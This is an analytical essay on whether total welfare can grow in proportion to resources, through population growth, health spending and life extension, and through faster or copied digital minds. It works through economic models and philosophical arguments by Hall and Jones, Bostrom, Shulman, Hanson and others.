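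If the American population stopped growing, doubling consumption from its 2006 level would add only about 14% to total welfare. Parents' decisions about how many children to have, rather than a lack of resources, keep population from growing as fast as consumption, and few parents are trying to maximize total welfare.

Human biology doesn't prevent births from eventually producing an enormous population. Growth of 1% a year would multiply a population ten-billionfold in about 2,300 years. The world's population grew by about 0.5% a year between 1500 and 2018, roughly a sixteenfold increase, and at that rate the same ten-billionfold growth would take about 4,600 years. The Earth couldn't support nearly that many people, so resources would have to grow as well. But if a civilisation had access to vastly more resources, slow human reproduction would limit its population only temporarily. Whether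 people would want to keep having that many children is much harder to predict, because two generations of falling fertility are weak evidence about the next two thousand years.

### Whether more people lower income per person

If newcomers reduced everyone else's income, counting them separately from consumption growth would make population growth look more beneficial than it was. Adhami and colleagues don't address whether newcomers had this effect, and say that their accounting therefore can't show whether fertility is too low.

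Eden and Kuruc use a model in which output depends on labour, machines, natural resources and the stock of ideas. If natural resources stay fixed and prices are competitive, increasing people and machines by 1% lowers income per person by 1% times the share of income that natural resources earn. If that share is 5%, income per person falls by 0.05%. But more people also produce more ideas, which increase output.

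*Marginal Benefits of Population* (Eden and Kuruc 2023), an earlier version of the paper, estimates both effects. A population that is 1% larger in the long run raises productivity by 0.2% to 0.6%, while sharing natural resources among more people lowers income per person by 0.02% to 0.1%. On net, income per person rises by 0.1% to 0.58%. The later version adds that the natural-resource share of world income is below 5% and has not trended upward over half a century in which the population doubled. If land and minerals were becoming a serious constraint, their owners should have been able to claim a growing share.

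That is decent evidence about resources with owners and prices, but nobody pays for a stable climate or most ecosystem services. Eden and Kuruc extend the model to include some of these benefits, and the possibility that a larger population shrinks the supply of natural resources, without reversing the result. However, they assume that people manage nature sustainably. They also restrict the claim to populations near today's size, so it does not support multiplying the number of Americans by 48.

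Other economists are less enthusiastic about population growth. Dasgupta and co-authors (2021) argue that adequate incomes for everyone would require a much smaller population. Eden and Kuruc object that their model has no way for more people to raise incomes. The former British financial regulator Turner (2025), in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline*, argues that persistently high fertility holds back investment in education and infrastructure and keeps families poor for generations. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, disputes a different argument for decline, that it would do much to protect the environment.

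Turner's conclusions and those of Eden and Kuruc could both be largely right. Turner is concerned with poor countries whose populations are growing rapidly, which have many children to educate at once, whereas Eden and Kuruc compare stable populations of different sizes. *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* (Weil 2026) finds that timing matters even in a rich country. Continued low fertility would probably lower American living standards slightly, but only after a long delay, and a return to two children per woman would lower them for several decades first.

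On the total view, the effect of population growth on incomes is relatively unimportant. Suppose a 10% larger population eventually raises income per person by 3%. For people with a welfare of 4.87, this raises each person's welfare by about 0.6%. Total welfare therefore rises by 10.7%, nearly all of it from the additional people.

Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, questions whether larger populations make any life better. If twice as many people produce ideas twice as fast, the ten-billionth person is born earlier but finds the same stock of ideas. A larger population then produces more welfare per year, but not necessarily more over all of history. More people will have lived if humanity lasts until a fixed date. But total welfare could be the same if humanity lasts only until some number of people have lived, perhaps because dangerous inventions also arrive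 sooner.

### Births and added years

The figure of 4.87 is based on how much people who are already alive value staying alive. Adhami and colleagues also use it to value births. They acknowledge that this assumes an American who would need nearly 5% more consumption to accept a life 1% shorter would need the same increase to accept a 1% chance of never having been born.

They acknowledge that the two values could differ. An extra year in middle age might be worth more than an average year, because people have built up relationships and experiences by then, or less, because of poor health. They use the same value for both as a natural starting point, and test a lower value of life for everyone instead of a separate value for births. Someone with a person-affecting view would object to counting the births at all.

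For people who hold such a view, it matters where population growth came from. In *Supplemental Appendix for Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) recalculate the population of 24 mostly rich countries as if death rates at each age had not changed since the data began, which was in 1960 for most countries. They leave births and migration as they actually were. Without the changes in death rates, the population would have grown by 0.53% a year instead of 0.72%, so falling death rates explain about a quarter of the actual growth. In Italy and Japan they explain about three-quarters.

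## Spending on longer lives

Spending on longer lives may avoid diminishing returns without extra births. A woman who lives on $40,000 a year gains little from consuming another $1,000, but the same money would pay for nine more days at her present standard of living if it could keep her alive that long. How much this adds to total welfare depends on what an extra year costs and whether it is as good as the earlier ones.

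### Why richer people spend more on health

*The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) uses this idea to explain why Americans devote a growing share of their resources to health care. In its simplest model, the risk of death is the same at every age. A person divides each year's income between consumption, c, and health spending, h, which raises her life expectancy, x. Her lifetime welfare is x·u(c).

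Suppose that 1% more health spending lengthens life by λ%, and that 1% more consumption raises a year's welfare by ε%, as before. Moving a dollar from consumption to health then lengthens her life by a fraction λ/h and lowers her welfare per year by a fraction ε/c. At the best split these are equal, which gives

h/c = λ/ε

Under logarithmic welfare, 1/ε is the person's welfare in a year, so h/c = λ × ln(c/c0). With λ = 0.05 and a zero level c0 of $1,000, someone who consumes $20,000 a year should spend about $3,000 on health, or 13% of her income. Someone who consumes $400,000 should spend almost $120,000, or 23%. The share rises because extra consumption adds less and less to a year's welfare, while an extra year of life adds a full year of welfare.

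The health share stops rising if medicine stops working. If nobody could live past 100 at any price, λ would fall to zero for people close to that age and they would have no reason to spend more on health. In Hall and Jones's account, the share rises when the returns to consumption diminish faster than the returns to medicine. Their full model has separate death rates for each age group, and in the main version η is 2, so a year's welfare has a ceiling. The best health share exceeds 30% by 2050 in most versions, but it ranges from 23% to 45%. The lowest figure comes from a version with a nearly logarithmic curve, where the best share falls over time because they estimate that medicine does less to reduce death rates among the old.

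These percentages are estimates of the health share that would maximize welfare, not forecasts of what Americans will spend. The actual share has also risen, but more slowly. Hall and Jones put it at 15.4% in 2000, but they divide by consumption plus government purchases, which is less than GDP. Conversable Economist's *US Health Care Expenditures* (2025) puts health spending that year at 13.3% of GDP. The share of GDP reached 17.2% in 2010, barely moved for the rest of the decade, jumped during the pandemic and was back at 17.3% in 2022. Healthcare Economist's *HC Statistics* (2026) gives 18% for 2024. Federal projections summarised in CRFB's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise* put the share at 18.7% in 2026 and 20.6% in 2034. At that pace it would be about 24% of GDP by 2050, or roughly 28% on Hall and Jones's measure.

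The rising share of income spent on health doesn't prove their explanation, since prices and insurance also affect spending. They point out that the share has risen in almost every advanced country, despite very different health systems. But they admit that within the United States, health spending rises less than in proportion to a person's income, the opposite of what they predict. They suspect that insurance hides the effect of income by limiting people's choices.

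### If every extra year cost the same

Suppose that one person has a stock of resources, R, for her whole life. Each year costs k to sustain, whatever her age, plus c to enjoy. She can then afford R/(k + c) years, and her lifetime welfare is

R·u(c)/(k + c)

As with the number of people, the best level of consumption doesn't depend on R, so doubling the resources doubles both the years and the lifetime welfare. Here k takes the place of the fixed requirement per person. With logarithmic welfare and a zero level of $1,000, the best plans are as follows.

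| Cost of sustaining a year | Best consumption per year | Years per $1 million | Lifetime welfare per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,718 | 368 | 368 |
| $10,000 | $8,644 | 54 | 116 |
| $100,000 | $37,937 | 7.2 | 26 |

When each year costs more to sustain, it makes sense to live fewer years and live better in each. In every row of the table, though, lifetime welfare grows in proportion to resources. If sustaining a year of life costs $10,000, a budget of about $1.5 million pays for 80 years, including the extra spent on living well, and doubling the budget pays for 160. If nothing could keep a person alive past 80, doubling the budget would raise her lifetime welfare by only 53%, and doubling it again would add a further 26%.

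### What an extra year costs today

Present medicine is far from the linear case. Between 1950 and 2000, health rose from 5.2% to 15.4% of total American spending, while total spending per person roughly tripled, so health spending per person rose about ninefold. Life expectancy rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years, or 13%. Each doubling of health spending therefore came with about a 4% increase in life expectancy, or about three years, which gives the λ of 0.05. If anything, this overstates medicine's effect, because Hall and Jones assume that a third of the fall in non-accidental death rates had other causes, such as better education and less smoking.

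The cost of saving lives has also risen much faster than incomes. By their estimate, preventing one death among people in their early forties cost $160,000 in 1950 and $1.9 million in 2000, both in 2000 dollars. The cost also rises steeply with age. Saving a year of life in 2000 cost about $8,000 for children under five, $39,000 for people in their early fifties and $379,000 for people in their early nineties. From fifty onwards, the cost doubles about every 12 years of age. If the cost of sustaining another year kept doubling at that rate, each doubling of a large health budget would add only about 12 years of life. The length of life would then grow with the logarithm of resources, as a year's welfare does.

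Hall and Jones thought they might have been too pessimistic about medicine, because their simulations had life expectancy reaching only about 81.5 years by 2050, a slower rise than in the past. So far the simulations have been close. A straight line from 76.9 years in 2000 to 81.5 in 2050 passes through 79.1 in 2024, and actual life expectancy that year was 79, according to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026).

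The linear case would require medicine that stops ageing, so that an extra year of life costs no more at 150 than at 30. Bostrom (2026) imagines such medicine in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years.

Even then, accidents would limit how many years money could buy. In the $10,000 row of the table, $10 million pays for 536 years, but a person with that death rate would live through about 445 of them on average. With $100 million she could afford more than 5,000 years but would expect to live for only about 1,370. Beyond that point, extra money would have to go toward making her safer, for example through the backup copies of uploaded minds that Bostrom mentions, or toward raising her consumption.

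### Thinking faster

A digital mind might gain more years of experience without living longer by the calendar. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think thousands of times faster than people, perhaps millions. They argue that we should then measure the welfare someone gains from added life by the time she experiences rather than by clock time.

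Shulman and Bostrom cite an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond the human one. If so, each subjective year takes about the same resources at any of these speeds, and that amount replaces k in the formula. Closer to the limits of technology, a given increase in speed takes more hardware than it does at lower speeds. If doubling the speed took four times the hardware, a mind that doubled its hardware would gain only 41% more experience.

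But these rising costs matter only to a mind that is short of calendar time. Any other mind could run at a moderate speed for longer and keep paying the lower rate. Speed also makes it harder to keep company with slower minds. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human, waiting a day for a human friend to reply would feel like almost three years. It would need companions that also ran fast, or it would have to be content alone.

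Shulman and Bostrom consider this route especially relevant to person-affecting views because existing minds can gain from extra speed. Someone who holds such a view can refuse to fund a billion new digital minds because they don't exist yet, but that reason doesn't apply to a thousand existing minds that could each use a million times their present hardware. A person-affecting view therefore limits how many individuals have a claim on resources, but not how much each could benefit. The same applies to humans if medicine can extend their lives at a constant cost.

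### Whether later years are worth as much

The calculations so far assume that the nine-hundredth year of a life adds as much welfare as the thirtieth. Hall and Jones's explanation of health spending doesn't need this assumption. In one variant of their model, lifetime welfare is x^α·u(c), where α can be well below 1, so doubling the length of a life less than doubles its value. The best ratio of health spending to consumption is then αλ/ε, which still rises with income because ε falls. So the growth of health spending isn't evidence that people value long lives in proportion to their length.

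If keeping a person alive takes the same resources every year, the best consumption per year is again independent of R, but lifetime welfare grows as R^α, so α determines how close the growth is to proportional. According to Bostrom, surveys of how people value lives of different lengths typically put α between 0.65 and 0.85. With his middle value of 0.74, doubling a person's resources raises her lifetime welfare by 67%. A rich person with a fixed lifespan would gain much less, because her welfare grows only logarithmically.

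Bostrom uses this curve to ask when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) if it might either kill everyone or give them very long lives. He deliberately takes a person-affecting view that leaves out future generations. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if they survive. If all years count equally, the longer life is 35 times as good. Developing superintelligence immediately increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

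The answer depends heavily on how one values later years. The table applies his parameters to the same choice, assuming that a year of the longer life is no better than a year now.

| How years count | Value of 1,400 years relative to 40 | Highest acceptable risk of immediate death |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 35 | 97% |
| Diminishing value (α = 0.74) | 13.9 | 93% |
| 3% annual discount | 1.8 | 44% |
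| Both | 1.5 | 35% |

Bostrom's main models also let quality of life improve and risk fall over time, and a short delay is often best in them. In the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Another reason for caution about the 97% is that, in a note, he allows the probability to stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the simple model implies that killing 97% of humanity would be justified if the other 3% could then live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Adding up life-years across people is more controversial than adding them up within one life.

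It is also unclear how far one can extrapolate from the surveys. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. That may mean the added years are worth less to them, or only that they dislike gambling with their lives. And nobody has experience of choosing between 500 and 1,000 years. Besides the power curve, Bostrom tries an exponential one, which gives broadly similar results in his models but has a ceiling. If one applied it to undiscounted years, a 1,400-year life would have more than 99% of the maximum value for a life of any length. The power curve has no ceiling, and Bostrom reports that it usually fits the survey data better, but those data come from people making decisions about decades.

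Discounting is the biggest obstacle to proportionality. At 3% a year, even an endless life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, so a person who discounts at that rate soon gains almost nothing from further life extension. But the discount rate describes how much she cares now about a later year, not how good that year will be when she lives it. Someone predicting how much people would pay for a thousand extra years should therefore apply the discount, but a planner who adds up welfare as people experience it has no reason to. A digital mind that discounts only calendar time can also avoid most of the discount by running fast enough to experience its thousand years soon.

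Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) gives a better reason than impatience for caring less about distant years. McMahan argues that how much reason a person has now to care about a future good depends partly on how closely memories, intentions and character connect her present mind to the one that will enjoy it. This is why he thinks death is a smaller misfortune for a newborn than for a young adult, even though the newborn loses more years. A woman who lives another 900 years might by then remember nothing of her present life and share none of her present plans. On McMahan's account, she now has only a weak interest in her happiness at that time. The reply to discounting works here too, because whoever is alive in that year enjoys it fully and has a strong interest in the year after. So weak connections may reduce the demand for very long lives without lowering the welfare in them.

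Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that the later years of a very long life would be bad. His example is a character in a Karel Čapek play who has been 42 for three centuries and has become bored, cold and indifferent. Williams thought this resulted from living so long. If her character stays the same, everything that could matter to someone like her has already happened, and if it changes enough to give her new interests, it is doubtful that she has any reason now to look forward to them. If tedium halved yearly welfare every century, an endless life would contain only as much welfare as about 144 good years.

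John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that many pleasures don't wear out. People may want to climb a particular mountain only once, to prove that they can, but they go back to good food, music and sex after a suitable interval. Williams's argument is also about living forever, and a person who would run out of interests after 100,000 years could still have good reason to want the first 10,000. Boredom also depends partly on how human brains work. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as one of the mechanisms that reduce the pleasure of repeated experiences, and suggest that designers could weaken it in digital minds. A mind that never tired of repeating the same afternoon would be living a good life if welfare is pleasure, but the repetition might add little if welfare also requires achievement or growth.

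Limited memory makes Williams's dilemma less severe, because someone who has forgotten a novel can enjoy it again, but the same forgetting makes McMahan's worry worse. A mind could keep all its memories, but it would then need more resources each year as it aged. Suppose storing one year's memories takes 0.1% as many resources per year as everything else the mind needs. After 2,000 years, it would have used as much on storage as on everything else. Much later, storage would account for nearly all its resource use, and doubling its lifetime resources would give it only about 41% more years. Forgetting takes fewer resources, and few people think their early childhood was worthless because they can't recall it.

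Bostrom also considers the view that a human is like a cup that about seventy years of life will fill. He suspects its appeal comes from the illness, loneliness and poor prospects that now accompany old age, which his scenario removes. Many old people disagree with the view even under present conditions. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence against a limit at seventy, though it can't show what anyone would want at 700.

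### Extending a life or starting another

If a planner could also use resources to create new people, they would have to choose between doing that and extending lives. Suppose the options are one person living for 160 years or two people living for 80 years each, one after the other, with a welfare of 2 in every year. Both options contain 320 units of welfare. The total view ranks them equally if welfare adds up over a life, but most people probably prefer the longer life.

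Gustaf Arrhenius examined two ways to justify this preference in *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008). One is the critical-level view. With a threshold of 50 units per life, the long life contributes 270 and the two shorter ones together contribute 220, because the planner subtracts the threshold twice. The other is that an outcome is worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been. A person who dies at 80 could have had another 80 years, but if the second person never exists, nobody is worse off as a result. Arrhenius concluded that both ideas capture some common intuitions about longevity but have unacceptable implications elsewhere. For example, the critical-level view implies that adding pleasant lives below the threshold makes an outcome worse.

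The average view also favours the longer life, since average lifetime welfare is 320 instead of 160, and a person-affecting view favours it even more strongly. If additional welfare counts for less the more a life already contains, the total view favours the two shorter lives. With α = 0.74, they are together worth about 20% more than the long one. A planner maximising the total would then extend lives only up to a point and start new ones after that, so the total would again grow in proportion to resources.

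Costs can matter more than any of these considerations. Suppose raising and educating a child costs $300,000. Spread over an 80-year life, that is less than $4,000 a year. In 2000, saving one year of life for someone in her early nineties cost about a hundred times as much. On the total view, then, creating new lives is currently a far cheaper way to add years than extending life in extreme old age. If medicine could stop the cost of a year from rising with age, extending a life would be cheaper than creating one, because it doesn't require another childhood.

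Digital minds would need no childhood. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour deleting a mind as soon as a newer edition could do more valuable work on the same hardware. This could produce enormous numbers of short-lived mature minds that could have gone on for centuries. If dying young is a serious deprivation for someone who could live long, these minds would have an especially strong claim to resources for extending their lives. The turnover would be worse still if death is bad in itself, and not only because it prevents further good years. If each death counts as a loss of 10 units, an 80-year life loses an eighth of a unit per year lived, while a series of one-year lives loses 10 units per year.

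## Running more copies of a digital mind

Raising a child takes about two decades and, in the earlier example, $300,000. A company that had already developed a digital mind could start a second copy as soon as it had a free computer, and the copy would begin with everything the first had learned. Copying therefore comes closer than any other way of turning resources into more lives to making total welfare proportional to resources, and it could do so within years. This assumes that digital minds can have welfare and that a copy's welfare counts in full, which some philosophers doubt.

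### What another copy costs

Suppose a company spends $1 billion to develop a digital mind and $1,000 a year to run each copy. A budget of $2 billion then pays for a million copies for a year, and $4 billion pays for three million. Doubling the budget triples the number of copies because the company pays the development cost only once. That cost is a small share of larger budgets, so going from $100 billion to $200 billion almost exactly doubles the number of copies, from 99 million to 199 million. If every copy has the same welfare, total welfare grows at the same rate as the number of copies.

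Copies that doubled every month would increase ten-billionfold in less than three years, whereas humans would take about 2,300 years at 1% a year. But the supply of computers would have to double every month too. Shulman and Bostrom expect companies to keep building hardware as long as its output pays for its manufacture, so growth would depend on factories and power plants. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey in which at least one expert pointed out that the computing power used to train AI systems was growing 4.6-fold a year, while better algorithms were making it three times as effective each year. Together, these trends amount to almost 14-fold growth a year, or a ten-billionfold increase in about nine years. They are unlikely to last that long, and the total supply of computers may grow more slowly than the amount used for training. But even a much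 slower expansion would be far faster than human population growth through births.

Shulman and Bostrom also expect each copy to be cheap to support, because virtual housing and transport cost less than the physical kind and a digital mind wouldn't suffer from disease or pollution. The philosopher David Mathers objects, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, that they offer little argument for this and cite no source. He suggests checking the evidence, since people who speculate about the future often make the same assumption.

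His objection affects how much welfare a given stock of resources could produce, but not the proportionality. If a digital mind needed ten times as many resources as a human, doubling the resources would still double the number of minds. Proportionality only requires that the resources each copy needs stay roughly constant as the number of copies grows.

### Hanson's economy of emulated people

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagines that engineers learn to model small parts of the brain well enough to recreate a whole person on a computer before anyone can build human-level AI from scratch. He predicts that these emulated people, whom he later calls ems, would reproduce quickly by copying and drive wages down, while total wealth rose.

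In Hanson's account, wages fall because employers can profit by copying any emulated worker who earns more than she costs to run, and competition between the copies pushes down their pay. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever is needed to get two productive ems to compete for it. If hardware costs $1,000 a year and 10,000 copies share a training cost of $1 million, the first two parts come to $1,100 in the first year. In a passage from *The Age of Em* (2016) that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson compares this to Malthus's theory, in which wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

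In such an economy the number of ems would grow in proportion to hardware, because each em would keep consuming about the same amount. But competition among employers would not set consumption at the level that maximizes total welfare. If wages left ems at the zero level, a billion more of them would add nothing to the total, and if wages left them below that level, each new em would reduce it.

Hanson expects most ems to value their lives, even hard or short ones, because selection would favour ems that want to live and reproduce. This is weak evidence that their lives would be good, since selection would also favour ems that clung to bad lives. But poverty might be easier for an em to bear than for a human, because an em whose wage barely covers its hardware could still live without hunger or illness in pleasant virtual surroundings.

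Other work in economics supports parts of this picture. In Hanson's own growth model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, consumption per mind falls as fast as computer prices while the economy grows faster. In Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), output eventually becomes linear in computing power and labour, and wages approach the cost of the computing that could do the same work. Trammell and Korinek, however, find that full automation could raise or lower wages, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

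Growth could still be proportional if wages were higher. If every em earned three times its running costs and spent it all, the same resources would support a third as many ems, each with more to spend, and doubling the resources would still double their number. Growth would be less than proportional if wages kept rising as resources grew.

### What 1,000 copies add up to

Suppose a digital mind has welfare w over one year, and someone runs 1,000 copies of it for that year. If every copy counts, total welfare is 1,000w. If exact duplicates add nothing and the copies stay identical all year, total welfare is w. Or copies might count separately only once they diverge, perhaps because they receive different messages or talk to different people.

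| How copies count | 1,000 copies | 2,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy counts | 1,000w | 2,000w |
| Exact duplicates add nothing, and the copies never diverge | w | w |
| Copies count once they diverge, after one month | 917w | 1,833w |
| Copies count once they diverge, after eleven months | 84w | 168w |

If n copies spend a fraction s of the year in identical states, the third rule gives a total of w × (s + n(1 − s)). The time before the copies diverge lowers this total, but when n is large, doubling n still almost exactly doubles the total unless s is 1.

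A planner who thought exact duplicates add nothing could easily make the copies differ by giving each one a different view from its window. But it would be strange if 1,000 different views made otherwise identical years 1,000 times as valuable. Someone who thinks exact duplicates add nothing will probably want the copies to differ in more important ways.

Growth could then stop being proportional, because the number of importantly different lives may be limited. Suppose there are a million different kinds of afternoon and each copy gets one at random. A million copies would have about 632,000 different kinds, and two million would have about 865,000, an increase of 37%. With much larger numbers, further copies would add almost nothing. The real number of possible afternoons is vastly larger than a million, so this limit matters in practice only to someone who treats most of the differences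 between afternoons as unimportant.

### Whether duplicated experience counts twice

*Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or one. Bostrom calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and he defends Duplication. This question is separate from whether there are two people, since one person might have two identical experiences at once.

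Unification implies that copying a brain in agony adds no pain, so the pain is no reason to avoid making the copy. Bostrom finds it hard to believe that torturing a person could become less wrong because an exact copy of her brain state exists somewhere else.

He then considers an infinite universe, which he thinks is likely given the cosmological evidence. Random processes in such a universe would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. On Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would exist whatever they did. Duplication avoids this result, because a torturer still causes an additional pain. But if the universe already contains infinitely many instances of that pain, one more leaves the total infinite, so comparing total welfare requires a way to compare infinite sums.

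Another argument for counting identical experiences separately concerns evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin. In a universe large enough to contain every possible observation, a few observers will mistakenly read 3.1 kelvin. Bostrom explains that a reading of 2.7 is still good evidence, because far more observers will get that reading if it is correct. If identical experiences counted only once, this difference in frequency would disappear.

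Unification also makes a person's experiences depend on distant events. A brain might fail to produce an experience tonight because another brain in a faraway galaxy was in the same state millions of years ago.

Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom found. He thinks that all conscious life belongs to a single person. Zuboff imagines surgeons swapping the parts of two identical brains, piece by piece, until all the matter has changed places. Someone who started as one of the brains never seems to move during the operation, yet ends up on the other side of the table. Zuboff concludes that this person must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that each brain has its own experience at every moment, whichever person that experience belongs to.

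The argument from pain is the most persuasive of these, but some people may not extend it to happiness. Many who would be horrified by a second tortured copy probably feel no urge to run a second copy of a pleasant afternoon. They would need to explain why duplicated pain counts when duplicated pleasure doesn't. One possible explanation is that variety makes good lives better, while pain is bad however often it has happened before.

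Bostrom also asks when a second experience begins. An engineer could split every wire in a computer lengthwise with insulation, producing two computers that run the same mind. On his account, there are two experiences once the insulation is in place, because the two halves could then process different inputs. If the engineer only doubles each component and rejoins the outputs before the next step, there is still one experience.

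Twice the hardware doesn't always produce twice the experience. Backup circuits that rejoin after each step make a mind more reliable without adding to its welfare. But if the thickness of the wires makes no difference to the computation, two thin computers could have two experiences where one thick computer had one. Total welfare grows in proportion to hardware only if the design stays the same and the copies run independently. Bostrom concludes that some arrangements between these cases, such as those with unreliable parts, could produce a fractional number of identical experiences.

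Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also tentatively suggest that, other things equal, two independent runs of a program that produces experience create "twice as much" of it as one run.

### What counts as one digital individual

*How to Count AIs* (2026) opens with an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to improve a computer network, and asks whether there is now one agent or seventeen. The answer may depend on what its developers copy. They could copy only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or also its instructions or the entire conversation so far. Instances that share a conversation start out nearly identical, while instances that share only weights might have little else in common.

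Beckmann and Butlin consider the same problem for language models in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). They think the problem is hard mainly because a model's activities are distributed and disconnected. One criterion they discuss, especially important for beings that matter morally, is whether a candidate individual has coherent desires or values. They doubt that any single solution will prove clearly correct, and allow that a language model might host several minds of different kinds.

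*This Is So Claude!* (2026) suggests that a character's continuity may matter to users even if the underlying individual changes. A user attached to an AI companion might therefore accept any copy with the same character. But we can't infer how many beings have welfare from what users recognise and value.

On the total view, the number of individuals often doesn't matter. If each of the seventeen instances has an hour of happiness and duplicates count, there are seventeen hours of happiness whether they belong to one individual or to seventeen. The number matters more if welfare consists of satisfied desires. If all seventeen instances want the network to run well, and it does, perhaps only one desire has been satisfied if they share one coherent set of desires. Bostrom's arguments don't settle this case, because they concern experiences. The case that copying multiplies welfare is therefore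 stronger if welfare is pleasant experience than if it is getting what one wants.

### New people or the same person again

Suppose the owner of an existing digital mind starts 999 copies of it, each with a welfare of 2 over the year. If the copies are new people, a person-affecting view doesn't count their happiness as an improvement. But if they are further instances of the original person, their happiness might count as a gain of 1,998 for someone who exists anyway. Copying would then be almost as valuable on a person-affecting view as on the total view.

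But even if the copies are all in some sense one person, the original may not benefit from them. Once they diverge, a copy in Tokyo can't feel the pleasures of a copy in Berlin or remember them later. Someone with a person-affecting view might therefore say that the original gains nothing from the extra copies. The Forethought example of someone who wants 2,000 blissful copies of themselves doesn't refute this, because people can want things that don't improve their own lives.

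Whether instances count as one person or as separate people also matters on other views. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 1.5, 1,000 separate people contribute 500, while one person with 1,000 instances contributes 1,998.5, because the planner subtracts the threshold only once. Bostrom's surveys of how people value longer lives suggest a lower value for many instances of one person. If welfare diminishes across parallel copies as it does across later years, with α = 0.74, then 1,000 instances of one person are worth only about 166 times as much as one. That seems too pessimistic, since boredom and forgetting can't explain why a copy's first year should count for less.

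Shulman and Bostrom argue that most people would reject a strict person-affecting view, because it gives no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Mathers replies that this conflates two claims. Someone can accept that an action may be good without making any particular person better off, and still believe that creating happy people is neutral. They could support climate policy because it prevents harm to whoever lives later, yet see no reason to run another happy copy.

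Shulman and Bostrom describe asymmetric views that oppose creating bad lives but don't require creating good ones. On such a view, 1,000 happy copies may add nothing, while 1,000 miserable copies are 1,000 times as bad as one. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that if somebody else creates the copies, a person-affecting view no longer gives a reason to ignore them, because they now exist.

Humans could use this route only if someone could first emulate them. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes how this might be done, either by gradually replacing the brain with artificial parts or by scanning it and loading the result onto a computer. Bostrom and Shulman think being emulated could count as survival, as regaining consciousness after a coma does.

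Others doubt that a person would survive as an emulation, especially when the scan leaves the original brain intact. A woman who met her own emulation would probably not agree to die, even if she were told that she would live on in the computer. Survival is easier to believe in if her brain is replaced gradually, because there is no obvious moment when she stops existing, but that doesn't prove she still exists at the end.

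If emulations have welfare, a thousand of them add to the total whether or not the original person survives as any of them, so we don't need to settle that question to apply the total view. But someone who wants more life for herself has a reason to pay for an emulation only if it will be her. To pay for a thousand copies, she must also believe that all of them will be her, or that their welfare matters to her for some other reason.

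### One huge beneficiary or many ordinary ones

Shulman and Bostrom list fast reproduction as the first path to super-beneficiaries, since it could let digital minds outnumber humans. Mathers objects that super-beneficiaries are defined by their efficiency, and large numbers are not evidence of efficiency. A billion digital minds may produce more welfare than a million humans simply because they use more resources. He allows that Shulman and Bostrom may just have put their discussion of reproduction in the wrong section.

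The table separates the possibilities, using a human who turns one unit of resources into one unit of welfare as the standard.

| Case | Resources used | Total welfare | Welfare per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One digital mind with huge gains | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 digital minds with ordinary gains and ordinary costs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 digital minds with ordinary gains and very low costs | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

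Mathers is right that reproduction alone supports only the third case, where digital minds are no more efficient than humans. The fourth case also requires Shulman and Bostrom's separate claim that digital minds need few resources to support.

Total welfare can grow in proportion to resources even if every mind is ordinary and needs an ordinary amount of them. This growth doesn't require a single being with 1,000 times as much joy as a human, and it is unclear whether such a being is possible. The claim that digital minds use resources more efficiently than humans matters for a separate question, whether a human or a digital mind should get the next unit of resources.

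### How many digital minds experts expect

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. They asked participants to consider only digital minds with a welfare capacity (how much a being can be benefited or harmed) at least roughly equal to a typical human's.

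For one question, participants estimated how long it would take, after the first digital mind appears, for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. They had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

| Number of humans matched | Median answer | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
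| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are much longer than the medians because a few participants expected growth to take centuries. One reason for the short medians was that once a company can run one digital mind, it will probably have enough computers to run many. At least one participant assumed that each mind would need about as much computation as a human brain, or 10^15 operations a second. A trillion minds would then need 10^27 operations a second, and that much effective computing power might already exist when the first one appears. Others expected limits on energy, money or demand, or thought governments would intervene.

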